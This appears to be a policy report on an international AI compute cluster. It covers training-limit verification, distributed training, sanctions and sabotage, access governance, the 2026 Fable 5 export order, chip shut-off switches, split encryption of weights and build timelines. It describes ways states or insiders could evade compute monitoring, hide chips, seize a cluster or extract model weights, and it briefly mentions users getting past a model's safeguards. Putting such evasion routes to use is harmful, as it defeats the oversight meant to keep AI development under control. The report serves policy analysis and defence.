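| 10,000 | 2 days | 6 years | Usually possible |
| 100,000 | 6 hours | 8 months | Reliable |

Under MIRI's limit, a developer could complete a banned run in eight months at a site that satellites could not find. Intelsat for AGI sets its limit at 10²⁷ FLOP, and breaking it would take closer to 100,000 chips, which would be hard to conceal. A high limit is therefore much easier to enforce, but it bans much less training.

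Electricity records could help investigators decide where to look, because data centres use a lot of power at a steady rate. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too, so someone would still have to visit each suspicious site. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States alone. Power companies would also have to cooperate, and a government that was breaking the agreement could order its power companies to falsify their records.

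Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia shows how much outsiders can learn about a large data centre. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for its computers. Epoch AI expects it to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. Satellite images show workers clearing the land in October 2023. The first building was running by June 2025, when its cooling fans looked blurred in images because they were turning. A rival government would therefore have had about 20 months' warning.

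To estimate the site's computing power, Epoch counted and measured the cooling units, worked out how much heat they could remove, and inferred the electricity use from that. It then estimated the number and type of chips from Huawei's sales. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch checked the power estimate against the substation and backup generators.

Satellites can't see which chips are inside a data centre, so estimates of its computing power could be wrong. Xataka cites an estimate that Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as Huawei's. If Huawei had secretly filled its Horinger buildings with Nvidia's chips, the site would have about 200,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger is evidence that analysts can measure a large data centre, but Huawei announced the site publicly, so it isn't evidence that they could find a hidden one. Koopmanschap and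 Barten can't rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Whistleblowers might reveal what satellites miss, including small sites and false declarations. MIRI's draft would forbid retaliation against them, cancel any secrecy agreement that stopped them from reporting a violation, and offer asylum to them and their families. It would also let American and Chinese officials interview researchers, which seems manageable because Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff. The EU already protects people who report breaches of its AI Act, but there is no international system like the one in the draft.

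History suggests that whistleblowers can be valuable but slow to come forward. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification and that countries have violated it. The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 but secretly ran a huge germ-weapons programme. Western governments learned much of what they knew about its scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected in 1989. A secret AI project with a hundred chips would need far fewer people, so it is less likely that one of them would talk.

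### The dispute over distributed training

Distributed training weakens any limit based on the size of a site, because one run can use chips at several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this the core problem with exempting small clusters from monitoring. Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told Transformer that fears about training runs split across many sites are overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough computing power for a frontier run, even across many sites, so governments could watch those companies' chip purchases. Building many small data centres would still cost millions or billions of dollars, and linking them would require visible construction work. Cloud companies could share information to catch a customer who divided a run among them.

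In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) fear that cloud customers will split their work to stay below reporting thresholds, and say customer checks and workload monitoring are not improving fast enough to prevent it. They also worry about projects that use computing power from volunteers around the world, with nobody in overall charge. A government could not stop such a run by giving an order to one company or shutting down one building.

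The two sides partly agree. Kryś and colleagues accept that distributed training does not reduce the compute a developer needs. They expect the largest companies to stay ahead and export controls to remain useful. Transformer warns that governments may find training harder to track as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, because this method needs less communication between chips.

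The answer also depends on the training limit. Heim and Pilz discuss frontier runs, which need so many chips that few companies can afford them. Their argument is convincing for a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP but much weaker for MIRI's limit, which a thousand H100s could exceed in three weeks. At the 2025 price, those chips would cost about $31 million, which many companies and every government could afford. At that limit, Kryś and colleagues' worries seem justified.

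The most useful countermeasure is probably to count chips by owner and customer as well as by site. Cloud companies would all need to identify customers in the same way and report to one authority, which could add up what each customer rented. MIRI's draft already treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster, wherever they are, and forbids owners from splitting a cluster to avoid declaring it. Governments would also make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of smaller numbers of chips.

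Kryś and colleagues suggest extending export controls to some of the networking equipment used in AI servers. MIRI's draft goes further and would restrict research into training methods that work outside monitored facilities. This restriction might slow progress on such methods, but researchers have already published a lot of work on them, and the largest AI companies want them because they struggle to get enough power at one site.

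### Countries that stay out

China is the only country outside the American alliance system that could soon build a frontier-scale project of its own. ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 that China could use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. It got nearly the same figure by two methods, counting chips and estimating how much computing Chinese models need, but warned that the true number could be very different. In October, the Institute for Progress put the total at 4.6 million, according to ServerNews. Both estimates include chips that Chinese users rent abroad. Horinger accounts for only about 3% of the lower figure.

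China's chip production is small compared with Nvidia's. ServerNews reports an Epoch AI estimate that in 2026 Huawei will make chips with less than 4% of the combined computing power of the chips Nvidia ships. The main obstacle is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

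These comparisons matter less for a ban than for a race, because China could break a training limit without matching Nvidia. If Horinger's chips achieved the rate assumed in the table, they would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours and 10²⁷ in just over nine months. Chip controls can't stop China from training above either limit, though they could help the cluster stay ahead.

Supply controls also depend on whether the suppliers want to restrict sales. Since January 2026, the US government has been willing to consider exports to China of the H200, a more capable version of Nvidia's H100. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that 3 million H200s in one year would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029.

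The controls would work much better against countries that make no advanced chips. Under MIRI's draft, members would normally refuse to sell countries outside the agreement AI chips or the equipment for making them. Members could then block those countries from renting chips or using AI models online. A country cut off like this could keep using the chips it had but would struggle to replace them.

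### Sanctions and sabotage

Scher and colleagues propose that if a country broke their draft agreement or began a dangerous project outside it, other governments should start with trade sanctions, frozen assets and visa bans. These governments could also appeal to the UN Security Council, though the United States and China can both veto its decisions. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and either hand over its large chip clusters or disable them. Scher and colleagues admit that such rules can fail. North Korea, for example, left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

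The draft would allow governments, as a last resort, to sabotage AI projects with cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb data centres. They would have to explain publicly what they were attacking and why, limit the harm to civilians, and stop once the danger had passed. The other members would promise not to retaliate, but that promise would not bind the most likely target, a country that had never signed.

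The threat is meant to make such attacks unnecessary, because a government that expects to lose an illegal data centre before it finishes training a model has little reason to build one. This works only if its rivals can find the site in time and are willing to face the consequences of attacking it. They would have plenty of time to find a site like Horinger, but almost none to find a thousand hidden chips being used for a three-week run. Once training was over, copies of the model could survive the destruction of the building.

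Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that gathering chips in declared facilities makes them easier to target. But this also gives governments that fear an attack a reason to cheat by hiding some chips. An exclusive cluster would be especially exposed, since everyone would know where it was.

The draft's precedents are attacks on much weaker countries. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to wreck many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, and both bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Operation Desert Fox, a 1998 bombing campaign, targeted Iraq's weapons programmes. China has nuclear weapons, which Iran and Iraq did not, so an air strike on a Chinese data centre could start a nuclear war. A cyberattack would be less dangerous but might delay a project by only a few months.

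Governments could also attack a data centre by mistake, because outsiders can measure its cooling equipment but can't see what its chips are doing. Under the draft, the Executive Council would review an attack only after it had happened. Force would be least risky against countries with few chips and no nuclear weapons, but a chip embargo would already keep most of them from building a large data centre.

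## Controlling who uses the cluster and what they run

An exclusive cluster would be the only legal place to train a large model, so its managers would have more power over research than the managers of any existing laboratory. Suppose a team of Canadian biologists wants to train a model that designs proteins for new medicines, and the run needs 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times MAGIC's limit. The team couldn't legally train it outside the cluster. If each chip achieved 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the run would take about 23 days on 10,000 H100s.

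### One project's path through the facility

Scientists already compete for time on shared machines. A group that wants beam time at CERN usually sends a proposal to a committee of physicists, who judge whether the experiment is worthwhile and practical. The committee advises CERN's Research Board, which makes the decision, and a coordinator then schedules the experiment. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership, also uses expert reviewers for its largest grants of computing time. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot programme that began in 2024, takes short proposals from researchers at American institutions and matches them with computers that government agencies and companies provide.

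Reviewers for these programmes mostly ask whether the research is good and whether the applicants can use the machine. The cluster's reviewers would also have to ask whether anyone should do the research at all. The biologists could rent chips from a cloud company if EuroHPC rejected them, but if the cluster's reviewers rejected them, they couldn't legally train the model anywhere. They would therefore need a right of appeal to people who had no part in the original decision.

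Applying could expose a team's secrets, because reviewers would want to see its code and data, and some of them would come from rival countries or companies. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial of a partial solution by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. They put a model and a biology dataset inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that hides its contents even from the machine's operator. The institute could test the model without seeing its weights, and Anthropic couldn't see the test data. The evaluation took less than two hours, but the partners used public data and GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, as stand-ins. The method is also better suited to testing a finished model than to judging a plan, because a person has to read the plan.

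*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* describes a more detailed risk review. The plan is for a project run by the US government alone, but much of it would suit an international one. A civilian-led board of technical experts would vote before the main phase of training, after it, before staff used the model internally, and whenever staff wanted to give the model access to more systems or data. Each vote would need a supermajority, and the researchers would first have to present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the risk was acceptable. The biologists would therefore need several approvals for one model, and they could lose their place in the queue if one was delayed.

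The board would concentrate on the largest runs, so a team could debug its code without a vote. A dishonest applicant might exploit this by splitting a dangerous project into small jobs that each looked harmless, so reviewers would have to assess each team's jobs together.

The plan also separates the people who estimate risks from those who decide whether to accept them, because pressure to go ahead can distort the estimates. Staff who disagreed with a decision could challenge it anonymously through a representative. This follows the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a panel of three reviews such complaints. For the board, the plan cites US bodies whose members the president appoints and the Senate confirms. An international board would need another way to appoint members, and governments might choose people who would approve their own scientists' projects and block a rival's.

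Next, the facility would have to decide whom to let in. CERN admits visiting scientists mainly through their institutes and doesn't ask them for security clearances. But politics can still limit access. In November 2024, CERN ended its cooperation with Russia over the invasion of Ukraine, and researchers at most Russian institutes lost access.

The biologists might need only a light check if they could use their model but not copy its weights. The cluster's engineers would be a bigger risk. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, points out that building a large language model takes many teams, so many people get access to the weights.

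If each country vetted its own citizens, the others would have to trust a government that might be sending spies. If the members vetted everyone jointly, their intelligence agencies would have to share files, which is possible in a small alliance but hard to imagine between the United States and China. Strict security can also deter good researchers. Forethought expects leading American researchers to accept it more willingly at an international project than at one their government runs alone.

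Once approved, the biologists would still need computing time on the cluster. CERN allots time mostly on scientific merit. On LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland, the EU gets half the time and the countries that helped pay for the machine get the rest. Allotting time by merit would favour countries that already have strong laboratories, while allotting it by payment would favour rich ones. The IOCCR plan suggests quotas based on population and need, which would be fairer in one sense, but some countries might have few people able to use their quotas.

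The biologists' run would take less than 1% of a machine the size of Colossus 2. A frontier run could take all of it for weeks, and its backers would always have a reason to postpone smaller projects. A treaty could prevent this by reserving a fixed share of the machine for outside researchers.

Supercomputing centres already use software to enforce quotas, but a manager could override it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a stronger control, in which each chip counts its own operations and stops or slows down when its licensed budget runs out. A manager would then need a new licence to give a favoured team extra time, though a forged licence would defeat the system.

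Most people who use EuroHPC's machines never visit them. Remote access would let the biologists stay in Canada, but it would give hackers a way in. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends an "air gap", or separation from outside networks, which MAGIC would also use. The biologists would then have to travel to the site or give their code to its staff. Guarded terminals in member countries, linked to the cluster by private lines, would be more convenient but would break the air gap and give the members more places to protect.

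The facility would need to record who did what while the project ran. Google DeepMind's paper describes a dedicated team that continuously checks who has access to each part of the system and how they use that access. The cluster's managers could delete evidence of their own misuse, so copies of the logs should go automatically to several members. Those members could then see what everyone else was researching, unless the copies stayed encrypted until an investigation. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* suggests a special inspector general with technical expertise, who could run such investigations independently.

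Finally, the biologists would want to publish. CERN's founding convention requires it to make its results generally available and to stay out of military work. The cluster couldn't promise to make all its results available, because a model that designs medicines might also help someone design a toxin. It might let the team publish the proteins that worked but keep the model private and use it to answer approved questions from other scientists. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that anyone who obtains a model's weights could remove its safeguards and share an unrestricted version.

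Keeping the model secret would make the results harder to check. It would also let managers hide an embarrassing finding by calling it dangerous. That would be harder if every secrecy decision expired after a year or two unless an independent panel renewed it.

### The Fable 5 order

Even if the cluster's rules were fair, the government of the host country could override them. The US order against Fable 5 in June 2026 showed how quickly a host state can cut foreigners off from an AI model. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that it offered mainly to vetted organisations. On 12 June the US government ordered it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says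 the letter conveying the order gave no specific details of the security concern.

A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to respond. According to Key's *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* (2026), the company turned both models off for everyone, including Americans, because it found the nationality rule so complex to apply.

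The government was worried that users could get around Fable's safeguards. Amazon had warned it about this, according to a CNN report by Gold (2026), *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models*. Anthropic replied that the workaround had exposed only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. On 26 June the department eased some of the restrictions on Mythos, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards for future models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, notes that the department can withdraw access again.

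The episode suggests that a host could shut out its partners with a letter. The government didn't take the weights or occupy a building, and it is unclear whether export law even covers access to a model. At a cluster on American soil, "foreign nationals" would include most of the other members' scientists. The New York Times noted that the order could stop Anthropic's own staff in Canada and Britain from using the models, according to *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026). Both countries would be founders of Intelsat for AGI.

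A treaty could give the cluster legal protection that Anthropic, as an American company, doesn't have. Swiss officials, for example, may not enter CERN's premises without its consent. Such protection lasts only as long as the host respects it, so members would need some way to retaliate. After the Fable order, Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute similarly argued in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* that Europe should secure access to American models through contracts tied to data-centre investments and backed by credible trade threats.

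### Votes and shut-off switches

Supermajority votes are the easiest safeguard to introduce, because they need only a treaty. Under Intelsat for AGI, the United States would have most of the votes but couldn't release a model's weights without support from other founders. The rule would be useless if the host ignored it. Aarne and Petrie (2025) warn in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a large enough group could also pass rules that slow down the chips or models one country relies on, or that force a leading developer to share its technology. They expect major states to demand a veto.

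Shut-off switches are meant to make a seized cluster worthless. The simplest one, cutting the power to the building, works today, but only the people who control the building can count on using it, and after a seizure that would be the host.

Other members would need a switch inside the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design with thousands of tiny security blocks spread across each chip. Each block controls an essential piece of the circuitry and needs regular signed licences. When a licence runs out, the block causes faults that make the chip unusable. A host could block a "stop" command by cutting a cable, but that wouldn't keep these chips running, because they stop when no new licence arrives.

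This design also gets around a conflict between two safeguards. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* acknowledges that an air gap rules out a remote switch, but *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) points out that couriers could carry licences to the site on storage devices.

The members would have to decide how many signatures a licence needs. Suppose there are nine founders, as in Intelsat for AGI, and each has one signature:

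| Signatures needed to keep running | Founders who could stop the cluster by refusing | Allies a hostile host would need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All 9 | 0 |
| 5 | Any 5 | 4 |
| 6 | Any 4 | 5 |
| 9 | Any 1 | 8 |

Requiring all nine signatures gives the best protection against the host, but any founder could then block licences until the others met its demands. Requiring only one removes that risk but lets the host sign its own licences. Six seems a reasonable compromise, provided the host has fewer than five close allies among the founders. That isn't certain, because the group includes four of America's intelligence partners and several other countries that depend on America for defence.

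Aarne and Petrie describe a worse form of ransom, in which a country secretly breaks the locks on its own chips and then refuses to renew the licences for everyone else's. They suggest letting a majority extend the existing licences when members can't agree on new rules. With only three voting blocs, though, two could still combine against the third.

The length of each licence limits how long a host could keep using a cluster it had seized. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests licences lasting days, so that a broken connection wouldn't immediately stop the chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each update to the chips' rules might last three months. A host that seized a cluster the size of Colossus 2 just after a renewal could perform about 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a week, or two-thirds of Grok 4's training compute. In three months, it could perform more than eight times Grok 4's total.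 Short licences are therefore much safer if a host seizes the cluster, but they give members more chances to cause a shutdown by mistake or through a quarrel.

The signing keys would also be a target. Someone who stole enough of them could issue unlimited licences, and someone who destroyed them all could permanently disable the chips. Members can guard against destruction by keeping backups in several countries, but this also gives thieves more copies to target.

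They would have to trust the chips as well. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that any company in the supply chain could have built in a hidden weakness, and that creating a data centre which rival states all trust might take years of joint work. Aarne and Petrie propose passing everything through two security processors, one from each rival bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. They also propose taking one finished device in a thousand for detailed tests. If saboteurs had tampered with a thousand devices, the chance of catching at least one would be:

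1 − (1 − 1/1,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

That would somewhat deter large-scale sabotage. But Aarne and Petrie note that one compromised device might be enough to extract a powerful model, and the same tests would have only a 0.1% chance of catching that device.

Like the chip controls proposed for outside data centres, these switches aren't ready for use against a determined government. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites an estimate that convincing prototypes of one design would take about 18 months of concentrated work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which introduces that design, says early versions may have to compromise on security.

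### Encrypted and divided weights

Switches in the cluster's chips can't stop a host from copying a model onto a few dozen of the millions of chips American companies own, so Forethought would also divide the encrypted weights among the nine founders. Six of them would have to agree to unlock the weights.

Cryptographers can already do the dividing. The cluster could encrypt the weights with a secret key, *s*, and split the key by a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979. It would choose five random numbers, *a*₁ to *a*₅, and use them to define a curve:

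*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵

The first founder would receive the value *f*(1), the second *f*(2), and so on. Any six values are enough to work out the whole curve, including *f*(0), which is the key. In practice, the calculation uses a finite set of numbers so that five values reveal nothing about the key. The key could still be recovered if three founders lost their values, but any four founders could block access by refusing to cooperate.

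This lock wouldn't quite match Forethought's voting rules, which would let the United States veto the release of a model. Six other founders could still unlock the weights without the American share. To enforce the veto, the lock would have to require that share every time, which would let the United States deny everyone else the model.

The larger problem is that chips must decrypt the weights to use them. Once six founders had unlocked a model for everyday work, a host that stormed the data centre might find the decrypted weights in the machines' memory. Secure enclaves offer some protection, but *AI Security Priorities* points out that even the most advanced ones depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them could expose the weights. It proposes replacing them with a single purpose-built device, which would have fewer weak points.

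*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) instead splits the model so that each participant's computers hold only part of it. The parts keep changing together, so parts copied at different times don't fit together. The method assumes that any group of attackers has far less computing power than the whole system needs. That might hold for a network of many small participants, but it may not for Intelsat for AGI, because half of its machines would be in the United States.

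The facility's managers could also try to take it over, and they would already have passes and passwords. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes letting even junior technical staff halt a training run through a designated colleague, with approval from someone senior needed for a halt of more than an hour. This would help an honest employee who noticed an unauthorised run, unless the designated colleague was involved in the takeover. The US president could also order a halt, but because of the air gap the order would have to go through the same colleague.

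According to the plan, stopping an internal coup might require an emergency shutdown or military intervention. In an international cluster, the nearest soldiers would usually belong to the host country, so their intervention could lead to the host taking over the cluster.

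## How long the cluster would take to build

Governments would have to negotiate and ratify an agreement for an exclusive cluster, fund the project and choose a site. Whoever builds it would then have to secure electricity and chips, construct the buildings and install working computers. Done one after another, these steps could take about ten years. Many can overlap, so the opening date depends mostly on which steps have to wait for others.

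Ratification can't start until the negotiators finish, and parliaments are reluctant to pay for a project they haven't approved. But governments can choose a site while they are still arguing about votes, as CERN's founders did. The host can then apply for a grid connection, order transformers and clear land before the treaty takes effect, if it is willing to risk the money. The buyer should install chips as late as possible, because each generation is better than the last, but it must reserve them early. Fit-out has to wait for a finished building. Epoch AI allows 150 days between a completed roof and working computers, and longer if the cooling or power isn't ready.

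### How fast companies build

Companies have recently built several sites of the right size, and these provide the best evidence on construction. Analysts measure the sites by IT power, which supplies only the computers, or by total power, which includes cooling. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* usually takes total power to be 1.2 times IT power for companies like Google and Amazon and 1.4 times for others. The table applies those factors to Epoch AI's records of individual sites.

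| Site | Work began | First computers running | One gigawatt of total power | Time from start to one gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | February 2025 | By October 2025 | By June 2026 | 16 months |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | February 2024 | By June 2025 | By March 2026 | 25 months |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Spring 2024 | By September 2025 | November 2026 | About 30 months |
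| Hyperion, Louisiana | December 2024 | January 2028 (expected) | January 2028 (expected) | 36 months |

SpaceXAI saved time on Colossus 2 by starting with an existing building. It also avoided some of the wait for electricity by using gas turbines, which it placed just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. The earlier Colossus 1 was built even faster, in 122 days according to Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025). The company had been told to expect two years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. But Colossus 1 opened with only about a fifteenth of Colossus 2's current capacity.

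New Carlisle is a better guide to what a government might manage. Amazon cleared empty land there and opened the site in stages. According to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, seven buildings were running after 16 months, and the site passed one gigawatt in IT power alone after 32 months. An international cluster could also start work in its first buildings while contractors finished the rest. Huawei isn't much faster in China. Epoch AI estimates that each of its Horinger buildings takes about two years from the start of the shell to nearly full operation.

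Even these companies tend to finish late. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) forecast when five sites would reach one gigawatt of total power. By Epoch AI's later estimates, New Carlisle was about two months late, and Colossus 2 and Abilene were up to four months late. The other two, Meta's Prometheus and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta, were forecast to reach one gigawatt by May 2026 but still seem to have been slightly short in late November. Some of the apparent delay may come from revised estimates, since Epoch AI expects about one in five of its power figures to be wrong by a factor of more than 1.4.

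The same 2025 analysis put the typical capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. The total cost is closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of total power. Colossus 2 had cost about $35.8 billion by June 2026. In August, Epoch AI concluded from a study of Anthropic that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to the growth of frontier compute. Rich governments could also afford one such site, but they would have to agree on their shares and get the money approved by several legislatures, any of which could later cut its country's contribution.

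### Waiting for electricity

Getting power to a data centre in the United States now takes four years on average, up from 12 to 18 months in 2022, according to *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026). In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, a 100-megawatt connection takes seven years. The shell of a data centre takes only 18 to 24 months to build, so a builder who neglects the power supply may finish the building and be unable to power it.

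Companies typically ask for electricity within two years, but American power projects that started up in 2025 did so a median of five years after their first request to connect to the grid, Fortune (2026) reports. The International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory and the advanced packaging that joins memory to AI chips as obstacles, and measures the delays from several of them in years.

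To shorten the wait, PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, proposed in November 2026 a single 12-month study for large customers and new power plants together. PJM says this should be twice as fast as the present process. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* reports that PJM expects to open the first round in late November 2027. A cluster in that round would get its results around the end of 2028, and the utility might then have to build new lines. Developers had hoped for a federal shortcut, but Allsup (2026) describes a more fractured set of rules in *Data centers aren’t getting the federal fast lane they hoped for*.

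*Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that other grid operators' proposals emphasise flexible customers and customers that bring their own supply. Flexibility would suit a training cluster, because a training run can save its progress and stop for a few hours on a hot afternoon. Stopping is harder for a company that is answering millions of users' queries.

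Many builders generate their own electricity. At least three of the seven American sites in Stargate, the $500 billion programme of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, will use on-site gas plants, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). This saves time but costs more, because a plant needs spare turbines for breakdowns and maintenance. Lightwave's *AI drives data center power investment surge says International Energy Agency* cites an IEA estimate that on-site gas capacity must exceed demand by 30% to 70%. A site with 1.3 gigawatts of demand would therefore need about 1.7 to 2.2 gigawatts of turbines. The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* reports that GE Vernova alone had a backlog of 100 gigawatts of turbines in early 2026, and that some suppliers have committed their switchgear through 2028.

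A government could jump some of these queues. The US Defense Production Act of 1950, for example, lets the president put orders for national defence ahead of private ones. That would help with turbines, transformers and chips. Matching Colossus 2 would take about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Broadcom shipped more than that in the third quarter of 2026, but other customers have already reserved much of the industry's output.

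Electricity supply also limits which countries could host the cluster. By Epoch AI's estimate, Colossus 2 had about 1.25 gigawatts of IT power in late November 2026, or roughly 1.7 gigawatts in total. At full power, it would use the equivalent of about 5% of the electricity Britain generates, but more than a quarter of what Singapore uses on average. Singapore, the MAGIC paper's example of a neutral host, stopped approving new data centres for about three years from 2019, partly because of their energy use. A frontier cluster there would need large new power plants or power cables from neighbouring countries.

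Power can be ready before the computers are. According to Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*, new substations will be able to supply 1.8 gigawatts from December 2026, more than a year before the computers are expected to start. But Meta arranged the power early, and an international project couldn't do that until someone had chosen a site.

### What earlier international projects took

Earlier international projects are better evidence of how long the politics would take than of how long construction would take. In the table, the political phase runs from the first serious proposal or founding law until the project had legal authority.

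| Project | Political phase | Building phase |
|---|---|---|
| CERN | December 1949 to September 1954 | May 1954 to August 1957, for the first accelerator |
| Large Hadron Collider (LHC) | 1984 to December 1994 | December 1994 to September 2008 |
| ITER fusion reactor | November 1985 to October 2007 | 2007 to 2034, as now planned |
| Intelsat, interim system | August 1962 to August 1964 | To April 1965, for the first satellite |
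| EU AI gigafactories | February 2025 to January 2026 | Sites still unchosen when the law passed |

CERN's founders worked on the site and the convention at the same time. They picked Geneva in October 1952, nine months before twelve countries signed the convention, and local voters approved the site in a June 1953 referendum. Workers broke ground in May 1954, four months before the convention took effect. The convention took about 18 months to negotiate and another 15 to ratify. All the members were European, and none had to close a laboratory.

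ITER is a discouraging precedent, and its membership is closer to what an exclusive cluster would need. Its seven members include the United States, China, Russia and the EU. Reagan and Gorbachev endorsed the idea in 1985, but the partners didn't sign the final agreement until November 2006. They spent 18 months deadlocked over whether to build in France or Japan. They spent some of the other years designing the reactor, but a data centre would need less design work.

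We can learn much less from ITER's construction delays, because a cluster would mostly use equipment that companies already buy in bulk. ITER's engineers had to make enormous parts that nobody had made before, and its members insisted on supplying many of them separately so that each would learn the technology. The LHC also needed new kinds of magnets. Cost overruns helped push its completion from 2005 to 2007, and an electrical fault nine days after the first beam delayed collisions until November 2009. The cluster's members could still repeat ITER's mistake if each demanded a share of the contracts.

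Intelsat shows how a coalition can move quickly. Its founders signed an interim agreement on 20 August 1964 that took effect the same day and left the hardest questions about control for later. Comsat, the American company that managed the system, had already ordered the first satellite, so the launch came less than eight months after the signing. Negotiating and ratifying the permanent agreement took four years, from 1969 to 1973. Members could accept unsettled rules for a telephone satellite, but the risk would be much greater if the interim manager were building AGI, because the permanent rules might come too late to matter.

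The EU's AI gigafactories are the nearest current equivalent, though each would have only about 100,000 advanced chips and none would have a monopoly. The European Commission announced €20 billion for them in February 2025, and by June it had received 76 expressions of interest. The EU then had to change the law governing its supercomputing partnership, which took until January 2026. In those eleven months, SpaceXAI went from clearing land at Colossus 2 to running its first 239 megawatts. The EU already had institutions and budgets to work within, so a new organisation would probably take longer. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that private systems had outpaced those in government and academia.

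### Three schedules from January 2027

The following schedules assume that governments decide in January 2027 to build a cluster the size of the largest existing site. This assumption is optimistic, since no government has proposed such a cluster.

**A new treaty facility** would open around January 2033. Negotiators would need two years, slightly more than CERN's but far less than ITER's, and would sign at the end of 2028. Ratification would take all of 2029. If the treaty named the site and the host applied for power on signing, the site would get electricity in January 2033, assuming the average American wait. Construction could start when the treaty took effect in January 2030 and finish in mid-2032. Without the wait for power, the facility would therefore open only about six months earlier. A dispute over the site like ITER's would delay the opening into 2034.

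**A fast coalition build** could open in July 2029. A few allies would sign an interim agreement by the end of June 2027 and leave the full treaty for later, as Intelsat's founders did. They would also have to choose a site with a power supply by then, and construction would take two years. At Colossus 2's pace, the cluster would open in late 2028, but the coalition would probably need turbines that someone else had ordered. Buying a half-built site might be better. When OpenAI dropped its plan to expand at Abilene, Microsoft took over an adjacent 900-megawatt project.

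Local politics could upset this schedule. Lordstown, Ohio, which has a Stargate site, has banned future data centres, and residents have opposed the Stargate site in Michigan. A foreign-controlled facility with armed guards might be even less welcome, unless the host put it on a military base.

**A takeover or lease** could give the coalition a working cluster by October 2027, after six months of negotiation and a three-month handover. The lease itself can be very quick. Data Center Map dates Anthropic's lease at Colossus 2 to May 2026, and Anthropic was using the site from June. But Anthropic was an ordinary customer sharing the site with others. A coalition that needed the whole site would have to buy out its tenants or force them to leave.

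A government can take over private property faster when a law already allows it. President Wilson took control of America's railways within days in December 1917, using a law passed the previous year, and Congress settled the terms of compensation three months later. President Truman seized the steel mills in April 1952 without such a law, and the Supreme Court ruled against the seizure in June. Any American takeover should therefore start with Congress, and the government would still have to pay the owner. In the case of Colossus 2, the finished site will cost about $58 billion.

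The quickest schedule, which uses an existing site, also leaves the least time for safeguards. The site's chips would lack the members' shut-off switches, and thousands of workers from many organisations would have helped build it. Nearly all of the largest sites are also in the United States. The coalition could begin with less dangerous work while engineers replaced equipment and inspectors checked the buildings. If members insisted on the full set of controls first, the coalition would take over the site in October 2027 but start frontier training years later.

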